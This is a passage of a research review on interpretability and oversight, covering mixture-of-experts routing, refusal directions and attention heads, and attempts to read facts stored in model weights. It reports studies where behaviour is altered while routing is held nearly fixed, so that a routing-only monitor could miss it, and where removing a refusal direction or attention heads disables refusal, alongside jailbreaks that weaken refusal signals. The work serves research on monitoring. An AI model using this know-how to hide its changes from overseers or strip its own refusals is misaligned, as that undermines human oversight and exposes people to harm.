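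Changing the route at one layer can also change it at later layers, so it is unclear how the effect reaches the output. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped one expert at two or three chosen layers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B while the models read multiple-choice questions. The swaps changed the gap between the scores of the correct answer and a rival, on average by enough to turn an even choice between the two into about 53 to 47 in Qwen3.6 and 60 to 40 in Gemma 4. In more than 80 percent of cases in each model, the swaps also changed which experts at least one later layer used.

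Xu and colleagues then repeated the swaps while forcing every later layer to keep its original experts. The average size of the effect fell to 91.2 percent of its previous value in Qwen3.6 and 92.8 percent in Gemma 4. An expert swap can therefore change the answer through the hidden state, without any later routing change that a monitor could detect. Xu and colleagues caution that these percentages do not measure how much of the effect content carries, because pinning the experts also changes the effect being measured. Individual cases did depend on later routing. One method predicted the effects almost perfectly with the experts pinned, but with the experts free, its average error in Qwen3.6 was about half the size of the average effect.

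### Why a readable signal can mislead

Route changes that last for a whole response can have large effects on its text. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) had a language model label each sentence of other models' reasoning as one of six activities, including planning, carrying out a step and reflecting on earlier work. They identified the experts that the router selected unusually often during each activity and lowered those experts' scores to keep them from running. Across four models and four benchmarks, suppressing planning experts shortened responses by a median of 30.4 percent, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Suppressing the same number of random experts made responses longer in 14 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations.

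However, the labels did not reliably predict these effects. When Wang, Fayyaz and Peng suppressed the reflection experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, responses became 5 percent longer, even though reasoning models often waste words checking an answer they already have. Suppressing planning experts shortened responses by 22 percent, but it did not stop the model from planning. With those experts suppressed, the plans that the Qwen3.6 model wrote after reaching an answer were mostly plans to finish. In a sample of such moments, plans to wrap up outnumbered plans to try something new by 68 to 11, whereas without the intervention there had been 23 of each. The researchers found a useful control by looking at which experts were associated with an activity, but they needed experiments to learn what suppressing those experts did.

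Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, found a similar gap in a different kind of routing. A design called block attention residuals replaces the residual stream's running total with a weighted mixture. Before each attention or MLP sublayer runs, the model assigns directly readable weights to the token's starting vector, the summaries of completed blocks of layers, and the block in progress.

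Javadov examined two models of 0.6 billion parameters. The first was an ordinary model loaded into this design with its weights fixed by a formula. With *S* sources to choose from, the block in progress always received a weight of

$$\frac{e^{3}}{S-1+e^{3}},$$

which averages 0.84 over the network. Javadov measured 0.84. The model produced what looked like a detailed routing record, but the record was the same for every input.

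The second model had learned its weights during training. Javadov gave it 200 short lookup questions, removed one source at a time and scaled up the weights of the others to compensate. The effects are drops in the log-probability of the correct answer, and a drop of 6.38 makes the answer roughly 600 times less likely:

| Source removed | Weight in attention | Effect in attention | Weight in MLPs | Effect in MLPs |
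|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token's starting vector | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older completed blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Block in progress | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The source with the largest weight did not have the largest effect in either part of the network. An overseer who followed the largest weights in the MLPs would have missed the source that most affected the answers. The most recent completed block received nearly a tenth of the weight, but removing it made no detectable difference. This evidence is limited because the task was simple, the model answered only 54 percent of the questions correctly, and another source may compensate when one is removed. Still, it suggests that a large routing weight is not a reliable sign of importance.

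### Refusing and complying along similar routes

For oversight, the harder question is whether behaviour can change while the route stays the same. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, first compared how much routing differs between behaviours and between topics. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of expert probabilities, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no overlap. For each of a number of harmful requests, they gave the model a refusal and a compliant answer to read as if it had written them. They then compared this difference with the difference between refusals of two unrelated requests:

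| Model | Refusing and complying, same request | Refusing two different requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.005 | 0.031 |

The divergence between topics was about six times as large as the divergence between refusing and complying in two of the models, and 26 times as large in the third. This is surprising because refusals tend to be worded more like one another than like compliant answers. The difference looks smaller for Qwen3-30B-A3B when measured by the number of shared experts. Of the eight most-used experts in a layer, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request shared 7.2 on average, while two refusals of different requests shared 6.7.

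Two further comparisons support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Zhang and colleagues added a prefix designed to provoke a refusal to harmless coding and translation requests. The routing divergence between requests with and without the prefix was 0.010 for coding and 0.035 for translation, compared with 0.415 between coding and translation. But they measured routing only on the words of the original request, which are identical in both versions, so a small difference was likely. They also measured it before the model started to answer, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing on a prompt poorly predicts routing during the answer. Coding and translation were also an extreme contrast, because the translation sentences came from a collection of Cherokee and English texts.

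Zhang and colleagues also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with nearly the same wording, for example by replacing "destroy" with "create" in a request about a family's happiness. The average divergence within these pairs was 0.10, against about 0.23 between random requests of the same kind. They emphasise that the first number is smaller, but it is still more than two-fifths of the second. That is a lot for a change of a few words, so routing may carry some information about intent, though the comparison cannot show whether the routers responded to the intent or just to the replaced words.

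### Changing the content while holding the route

Zhang and colleagues then changed the model's behaviour directly. They recorded hidden states for contrasting examples, such as true and false answers to the same question, and estimated a direction that leads from one kind to the other. They removed the router-visible part of this direction before adding it to the hidden state. To keep the change from reaching later routers, they also ran the model without the change, saved the router-visible part of its hidden states, and restored that part at selected later layers in the changed run.

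Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over six MoE models. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models gave the true answer the highest probability 41.0 percent of the time before the intervention and 58.6 percent after. In another test, the researchers tried to replace a fact with a false alternative. The false version was more probable than the true one in 16.8 percent of cases before the intervention and 96.3 percent after. They also found that the technique made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

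The edited facts are the closest match to the problem a routing-only monitor faces, because the subject and the question stay the same and only the answer differs. However, the edits were imprecise. The models preferred the true answer to a question about a neighbouring fact 85.0 percent of the time before the edits and 22.9 percent afterwards. The intervention seems to have pushed the models towards the false answer in general, rather than changing only the targeted fact.

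The researchers also did not hold the route completely fixed. They protected 37 of the 48 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 22 of 32 in Mixtral-8x7B, so the routers in the remaining layers could have selected different experts. They report checking the router scores only for Mixtral on one of the three tasks, where the scores in most of the later layers were almost identical to those of the unmodified model. They report no such check for the TruthfulQA and fact-editing results, and a monitor that reads every layer might have detected a change.

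These experiments show that behaviour can change while the route stays nearly the same, if someone with full access to the model holds the route in place. They do not show that a model would do this on its own. The same check on Mixtral gives a reason to doubt it, since adding the direction without any protection changed the router scores in every later layer that Zhang and colleagues list. A behaviour change that arose inside the model might leave similar traces, because nothing would be removing them, but a monitor might or might not be able to recognise those traces.

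Training can also change content far more than routing, even when nobody restores router scores while the model runs. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning an MoE model, or training it further for a particular purpose. Standard fine-tuning noticeably changed how the model distributed tokens among its experts. A method called ExpertCondenser barely changed that distribution, but it changed the output of the MoE layers more than the other methods did. Its designers added components specifically to preserve the original routing, so this is not evidence that the effects of ordinary training are missing from routing logs. But a developer who compared routing logs from before and after training could wrongly conclude that ExpertCondenser had altered the model less than standard fine-tuning had.

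## The attention heads that turn detection into refusal

Zhang and colleagues found that in MoE models, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request use nearly the same experts, so the choice of experts probably doesn't determine whether the model refuses. Researchers have searched mainly dense models for the components that do, and have traced refusal there more closely than any other safety behaviour. Part of the refusal pathway runs through attention heads.

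### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

The search began with a simple result. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a chat model's hidden states over harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference, $r$. They could then remove that direction from any hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

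Here $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, and $h\cdot\hat r$ is how far $h$ points along it. When this change was made at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely lost the ability to refuse. Adding $r$ to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests.

The method does not establish what the direction represents. Models refuse most harmful requests, so the difference between the two averages could reflect the harm, the decision to refuse, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by including harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. The researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few tokens later, after formatting markers. The hidden states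 for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for other accepted requests at the second. In Llama 2, they measured a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, which means the two are almost at right angles (1 would mean the same direction).

Pushing a model's hidden state along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues instead asked models whether a request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a cake request from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction left it at "No". Pushing along the refusal direction also changed the answer for a bomb request from "Certainly"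 to "No".

This is good evidence that the directions have different functions, but it also casts doubt on the name "refusal direction". A reader commenting on the LessWrong summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction may simply trigger words associated with refusing. A monitor that read it might detect that the model was about to say no, but not what it was saying no to.

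The separation matters for oversight because one signal can change while the other stays much the same. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed its harmfulness signal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) makes a similar argument about languages with little training text. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and fine-tunes models to link the two directions.

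### Similar detection, different answers

If a model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it, some further step must connect recognition to response. Greg Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, calls this step routing and studies it through political censorship, where models from different developers respond very differently to the same questions. Routing here does not mean the routers in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models.

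Frank first trained probes to tell 24 questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party from 24 matched questions on other topics. The probes were perfect at every layer tested in all nine models, which means little. A hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on 48 questions can also fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. Frank then used a harder test, training each probe on five topics and testing it on a sixth. Separately, human raters classified four models' answers to sensitive questions in Chinese:

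| Model | Probe accuracy on a new topic | Accurate answers | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

An answer could fall into more than one category. The probe accuracies differ by about five percentage points, while the share of propaganda ranges from 0 to 94 percent, so detection does not determine the answer.

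The detection figures are less reliable than they look because they come from each model's best layer. Averaged over the middle and later layers, GLM-4-9B's accuracy was only 78.8 percent. The control questions also avoid Chinese politics, so a probe could score well just by detecting that topic, whether or not the question was sensitive.

Frank concludes that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, mostly installs routing and leaves the knowledge in place. The clearest support comes from GLM-Z1-9B, which refused some of 32 sensitive questions in Chinese but evidently had the facts, since it answered all 32 accurately in English. However, Frank compared different finished models, not the same model before and after post-training, so the claim that the routing appeared during post-training is an inference.

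The interventions are weaker evidence. Frank reports that removing the political direction from GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini removed the censorship and produced accurate answers. Refusals did disappear, but there had been only two to five in 48 questions. Among 32 answers that people rated, the number of accurate ones rose from 15 to 17 and the number of evasive ones fell from six to four.

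In Qwen3-8B, the same intervention caused factual errors. Of 96 answers, 39 percent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square, and 20 percent gave a wrong date. Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times the component along the direction, although subtracting it once would have removed it. An eightfold subtraction would change a component of 3 to −21, so the strength of the intervention may explain some of the errors. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because intervening on a direction for harmful requests never produced a wrong event. In this model, the signal that triggers censorship seems to overlap with knowledge of the censored subject.

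Frank's clearest example of detection without routing is Yi-1.5-9B. Probes could identify sensitive questions from its hidden states, yet it refused none of them in English and 6.2 percent in Chinese. Frank takes this to mean that post-training never connected detection to a censorship policy. But refusals are a poor measure of censorship by Frank's own account. Two Qwen3.5 models refused none of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and an AI judge gave their answers the highest possible score for following the party line. Yi may also have slanted its answers without refusing, but Frank reports no such score for it and left it out of the main results because of problems with its data.

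### A gate head and its amplifiers

In a second study, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B that connect detection to refusal. Frank paired 120 sensitive prompts with similar harmless ones. For example, the harmless match for "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" was the same question about the Berlin Wall.

Two of the four methods share a yardstick. The model writes a short answer to the harmless prompt, and Frank measures how much less likely that answer becomes after the sensitive prompt. Changing a head that promotes refusal should close part of this gap. The results for the head that Frank identifies as the gate in Qwen3-8B were:

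| Method | What Frank did | Result for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | Calculated how far each head's own output favours refusal words over the harmless answer | Under 1% of the total, 292nd of 1,152 heads |
| Directional intervention | Weakened the direction for sensitive content inside one head | Closed 1.8% of the gap, sixth among all heads |
| Interchange | Swapped one head's activity between the paired prompts | Closed 1.13% of the gap on sensitive prompts and opened 0.34% on harmless ones |
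| Knockout | Zeroed the head and repeated the attribution for later heads | Weakened 5 of the 6 later heads tested |

Direct attribution adds up what each head contributes to the final word scores and ignores its effects through later parts of the network. The other methods can show causation because they change the network. The interchange test identified the gate because it had an effect in both directions, whereas heads that only strengthen a signal already present should matter mainly on sensitive prompts. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data produced a combined effect as large as the one observed.

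In this account, refusal develops in three stages. Signs of sensitive content appear at layers 15 and 16. The gate, at layer 17, attends to the sensitive word and writes a small signal to the residual stream. Several later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers and which are mostly in layers 22 and 23, then add to the push towards refusal. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B have a similar sequence, with a gate at layer 13. Knocking out the gate weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

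The name "gate" overstates the role of a head with such small effects. The metric also captures more than refusal. Even a model that never refuses would be unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with an answer about the Berlin Wall, so a head that only carried the subject forward could close some of the gap. A comparison with ten random heads at similar depths is somewhat reassuring. Knocking out the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5 percent, compared with an average of 3.9 percent for the random heads and 7.7 percent for the most influential of them. Frank ran this check on only 20 pairs of prompts.

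Frank also tested whether removing heads changes what a model writes. People who did not know which heads were missing judged 33 of Phi-4-mini's responses to harmful requests in each condition:

| Heads removed | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 |

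The gate does not work as an on/off switch for refusal, perhaps because other heads compensate when it is knocked out. In Phi-4-mini, the leading amplifier pushed towards refusal more strongly after the knockout, as did one of the later heads tested in each of the other models. Removing 26 heads also had less effect than removing ten, perhaps because the larger group included some that work against refusal.

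The drop from 33 refusals to eight is the best evidence that attention heads control refusal in this model. The evidence would be stronger if Frank had also removed ten random heads from several layers for comparison. In Gemma-2-2B, removing all the selected groups of heads lowered refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, so the behavioural result did not replicate in a second model.

When Frank presented requests in an altered form, the signal at the gate weakened in all three models.

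Other researchers have found a similar split between attention heads. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that differ by one word and identifies heads that attend more to the word when it is harmful. It also finds separate heads that write towards the refusal direction while the model is responding.

### What an attention-only account leaves out

In Qwen3-8B, Frank attributes about 23 percent of the direct push towards refusal to MLP layers on varied prompts, and about 61 percent on prompts about a single topic. On one internal measure, disabling the leading MLP layers had a larger effect than disabling the gate. Frank has not worked out what those layers respond to.

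In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP components in four models. They looked for a small set of components where this would disable refusal nearly as well as removing the direction from the residual stream. Removing it from 28 to 48 percent of the components before the chosen layer was enough to reproduce 88 to 101 percent of the effect.

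In Phi-4-mini, the set contained two attention parts and nine MLPs. One of the attention parts is in layer 13, which also contains Frank's gate, so two quite different methods identified the same layer. Siu and colleagues found that attention made the largest individual contributions in every model and did most to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, while the MLPs added many smaller contributions. In Qwen3-4B, the outputs of two MLPs worked against refusal. Someone who monitored only the attention heads would see the parts that best distinguish harmful requests but miss most of the parts that contribute to the signal.

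Some models refuse without any attention heads. State-space models such as Falcon-Mamba read a text in order and keep a running memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, took the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba's coordinates. Removing the rotated direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 10.5 to 44.0 percent. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction raised the share to 41.5 percent, and removing a random direction left it at 9.0 percent.

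Zamba2 combines attention with state-space layers, so the two can be compared within one model. Removing the translated direction from the outputs of the attention layers raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.9 to 16.7 percent, while removing it from the state-space layers raised the rate to 93.3 percent. State-space layers can therefore also build a refusal signal, and in this model they appear to matter more than attention heads.

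Even in ordinary transformers, Bosco and Srinivasan could produce refusals without modifying attention. They tested Mistral 7B on 40 jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded without intervention. Adding the refusal direction to the MLP outputs stopped all 40, while adding it to the attention outputs stopped only six before the text became incoherent. But when they kept the direction and strength of the intervention the same, its location made little difference. These results show where an intervention can cause refusal, which may not be where the model normally computes it.

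Falcon-Mamba also shows that a readable control signal can predict harmfulness well without controlling refusal. Each of its layers computes a step size, a gate that sets how strongly a token affects the running memory. A probe on the step sizes ranked a harmful prompt above a similarly worded harmless one 95 percent of the time. Yet when Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step sizes with a constant, the model refused 23 of 24 harmful requests, compared with 22 before.

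### How readable the refusal pathway is

Frank's results show that researchers can find a refusal pathway, but not with the usual tool alone. Direct attribution in Qwen3-8B favours heads close to the output, which carry the finished signal, and a head in layer 35 ranked first in the initial data. An auditor who checked the 100 heads with the highest attribution would have missed the gate. Finding it took three further methods that require full access to the model. Frank ran the interchange test on only ten heads, so there may be other gates.

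Some of the parts that researchers find are easier to understand than others. The gate in Qwen3-8B is understandable because it attends to the sensitive word in one prompt and to punctuation in the harmless counterpart. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position, so a person can learn almost nothing from their attention patterns about what the model is refusing.

An overseer would also have to repeat the search for every model. Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads at very different depths. The candidate sometimes changed with the number of prompt pairs or the screening method. In Llama 3.2 3B, it moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120. In Llama 3.3 70B, two screening methods produced candidates 51 layers apart.

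Some differences between models are only differences in coordinates. When Frank copied the political direction from Qwen3-8B directly into GLM-4-9B, it had almost no effect, whereas Bosco and Srinivasan's rotated refusal directions worked across very different architectures. But the rotation only translates the signal between models and does not locate the heads or MLPs that produce it.

Single heads seem to be less informative in larger models. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, and intervening on the most influential head always had a weaker effect in the larger model. The decrease was slight in Qwen3 but more than fiftyfold between the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The most capable models may therefore spread the decision to refuse over more heads than the small models where researchers have traced it.

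Even a complete map of the refusal pathway would cover only one kind of response. Qwen3-8B refused 25 percent of sensitive questions in Chinese, while the two Qwen3.5 models refused none but gave more slanted answers. The size of the increase in slant is uncertain because the scores come from a single AI judge, which tends to report political bias more often than people do. But a monitor built to detect refusal in the older model could flag nothing even if the newer models answered every question with propaganda.

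## How far stored knowledge can be read

A monitor that reads only control pathways looks most attractive if nobody can read a network's knowledge. Attempts to find individual facts in a model's weights have had mostly disappointing results, but tools that read hidden states while a model processes a prompt have improved quickly, and some now produce descriptions in plain English.

### The idea that facts have addresses

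Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP layer works like a lookup table. A neuron's input weights act as a key, and its output vector is the value that the layer retrieves when the key matches. If $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of neuron *i* and $f$ is the activation function, the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i.$$

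The formula describes any simple MLP. Geva and colleagues added evidence that the keys match recognisable patterns in text. People read the passages that most activated a sample of neurons in a small model and found at least one pattern for each one, usually wording in the early layers and subject matter in the later ones. They found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, so even this early evidence did not suggest one entry per neuron.

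In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues made the stronger claim that a few neurons express a particular fact. They gave BERT several differently worded sentences with the same missing fact, such as the capital of Ireland, and kept the neurons that had high attribution scores for most of the wordings. This left about four neurons per fact. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the right answer by about 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31 percent. Editing these neurons to change a fact worked only about a third of the time. Balogh later found that in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, zeroing neurons chosen by the same method usually made the right answer more likely.

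Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in whole layers instead. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then replaced one hidden state at a time with its value from the run without noise. Restoring a middle-layer state at the last token of the name often brought the answer back, and the MLPs in the middle layers seemed to contribute most.

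Their editing method, ROME, treats the output matrix $W$ of one of these MLPs as a store of keys and values. To change a fact, it takes the key $k_*$ that the subject's name produces and computes a value $v_*$ that leads to the new answer. In simplified form, the edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and any key at right angles to $k_*$ gives the same result as before. The full method also accounts for how often other keys occur, so that the edit changes their results less. One such edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in the model, which then completed related prompts as if the tower were there.

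ROME can change what a model answers, but its success is not evidence that the original fact was in the matrix it changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relation between how strongly Meng and colleagues' noise experiment pointed to a layer and how well an edit to that layer worked. Many facts could be changed at layers where the experiment had found little sign of them.

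### A lookup that researchers could not take apart

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain the lookup itself. They used about 1,500 athletes to study how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, and they could follow much of the process. The early MLP layers combine the tokens of the athlete's name. After a few layers, a simple probe can read the sport from the hidden state at the name's last token. Attention then moves this information to the position where the model predicts the sport.

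But the team could not break down the computation inside those early MLPs into steps that a person could follow, and they suggested that such steps may not exist. A network that adds numbers can compute intermediate results, such as the digit to carry, because the same rule applies to every sum. Nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network has to memorise the pair, and dividing the task into meaningful parts would not help. If that is correct, the only general way to read this kind of memory is to supply a name and look at the output.

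### How facts can share neurons

A toy network shows how a network can store facts without a separate neuron for each one. It takes a first name and a last name, and should output "famous" only if both belong to the same one of eight athletes. Each of its six neurons covers four athletes, and each athlete is covered by three neurons. Neuron 1 covers Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning and Lionel Messi. It adds 1 for any of their first names and 1 for any of their last names, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero, so it reaches 1 only if both names come from its group. The network outputs "famous" if the six neurons add up to more than 2.5.

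| Input | Neurons that reach 1 | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3 and 5 | 3 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1 and 3 | 2 | not famous |
| Peyton Jordan | 5 | 1 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | none | 0 | not famous |

The saving grows quickly with the number of names, and 12 neurons are enough for 64 athletes.

No single neuron in this network stores Peyton Manning. Zeroing neuron 1 makes the network forget Manning, but also the other three athletes. Zeroing only the weight from "Peyton" to neuron 1 lowers Manning's total to 2 and leaves the other athletes unaffected. The same edit works just as well at neuron 3 or neuron 5, so its success at any one of them doesn't show that the fact is stored there. Something similar may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in so many layers.

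A second design needs only two neurons for any number of athletes, as long as no name occurs twice. It gives each first name a different number and the matching last name the opposite number, such as +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, and +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. One neuron fires if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. "Peyton Manning" adds up to 0, so neither neuron fires, while "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1, so the first one does. A log of active neurons would be blank for every athlete this network has memorised. A six-neuron network that learned the task from examples used a mixture of both designs.

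Anyone with the weights of either handcrafted network could still list all of its athletes, because every weight belongs to a known name. So spreading facts over shared neurons does not by itself make them unreadable. In a language model, though, an MLP receives hidden states instead of names, and the pattern that stands for Peyton Manning exists only after earlier layers have processed the text. Someone with only that MLP's weights would not know which patterns to look up.

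Cammarata doubts that real networks pack unrelated things together as the six-neuron network does. The best-known example of superposition came from an image classifier, where a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. When a neuron seems to have several functions, they usually turn out to be related. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

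If this holds generally, facts share neurons mostly with related facts, and a reader has much less to untangle. *The Expert Strikes Back* also suggests this, since it found the neurons inside MoE experts relatively easy to label. But a label does not list the facts the model has learned. One of Cammarata's neurons responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. From this, a person could tell that the model has learned something about the Titanic, but would have to query the model to find out what date it gives for the sinking.

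### Taking activity and weights apart

Researchers who thought neurons were the wrong unit of analysis turned to sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries were supposed to list a model's concepts. Early versions lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that replacing one layer's activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction left a model predicting text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

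Bushnaq also explained why the usual scores made SAEs look better than this. A dictionary that captures only half or even a tenth of a model's features might raise the average prediction error only slightly. Rare facts are especially easy to lose this way. If a fact matters for one token in a million, and losing it raises the error on that token by 10, the average error rises by 0.00001.

The same caution applies to neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire removed the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in an MoE model, the error rose by only 2.9 percent. This is good evidence that most of what the model does on ordinary text involves few neurons at a time, but we can learn little from it about knowledge that ordinary text seldom requires. As testingthewaters notes, one of the original reasons for interpretability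 was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen, and a neuron's label can only reflect the text that someone has run through the model.

Transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda described in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), bring researchers closer to reading the weights. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder imitates what an MLP layer does to its input, using many units but activating only a few at once. Each unit has fixed input and output vectors, so researchers can calculate how strongly one unit would affect another in a later layer without running a prompt. But they train the transcoder on a sample of text, and nothing in that training leads it to form a unit for something the sample never activates.

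Another approach divides the weights directly. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and train the pieces so that the network needs as few of them as possible on each input. To test whether an input needs a piece, they randomly weaken the pieces that seem unnecessary and check whether the output changes. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models. The pieces are parts of the stored network, so they are closer to an inventory than anything an SAE produces. But the method relies on inputs to determine which pieces belong together, and someone would still have to work out what each piece does.

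It may be easier to separate memorised material from general skills than to read either. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, measured how much a model's error rises when its weights move slightly in different directions. Moving them in a direction that many texts depend on raises the average error sharply, while moving them in one that serves a single memorised passage hardly affects it. When they removed the directions with little effect from some MLP layers, the models largely lost the ability to recite training data but kept most of their logical reasoning.

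The separation was imperfect, because removing memorised material also impaired arithmetic and the recall of facts without a supporting text. The method also treated memorised material as a whole, so Merullo and colleagues could remove much of it without finding out what it was. A developer who wanted to know whether a model had memorised a particular document would have to test for that document.

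### Translating activity into text

Tools that read a model while it runs have progressed faster. The simplest multiply a hidden state by a matrix and list the words that score highest. Anthropic's October 2026 research updates describe the J++ lens, which uses one such matrix per layer to read out concepts that a model represents midway through its computation. It surfaces the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the previous version.

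Other tools use a language model as the reader. *LatentQA* trains one to answer open-ended questions about another model's hidden states, which allows much richer answers than a probe's single number. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed need no questions. One copy of the model describes a hidden state $h$, and a second copy turns the description into a reconstruction $\hat h$. Training rewards both for raising

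$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in the hidden states.

Some of the descriptions capture information that the model later uses. Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's real hidden state. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" or "house" replaced it about half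 the time. Replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction had no effect, so the description did not capture everything the plan depended on.

The training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, and many details are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. An overseer can check claims about the text against the text itself, but has no such check for claims about what the model was planning, which are usually the ones an overseer cares about.

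Another problem with question-answering tools is that a question suggests an answer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own versions of these tools, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 percent. When asked about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one of these tools gave a made-up explanation involving memorable brand names.

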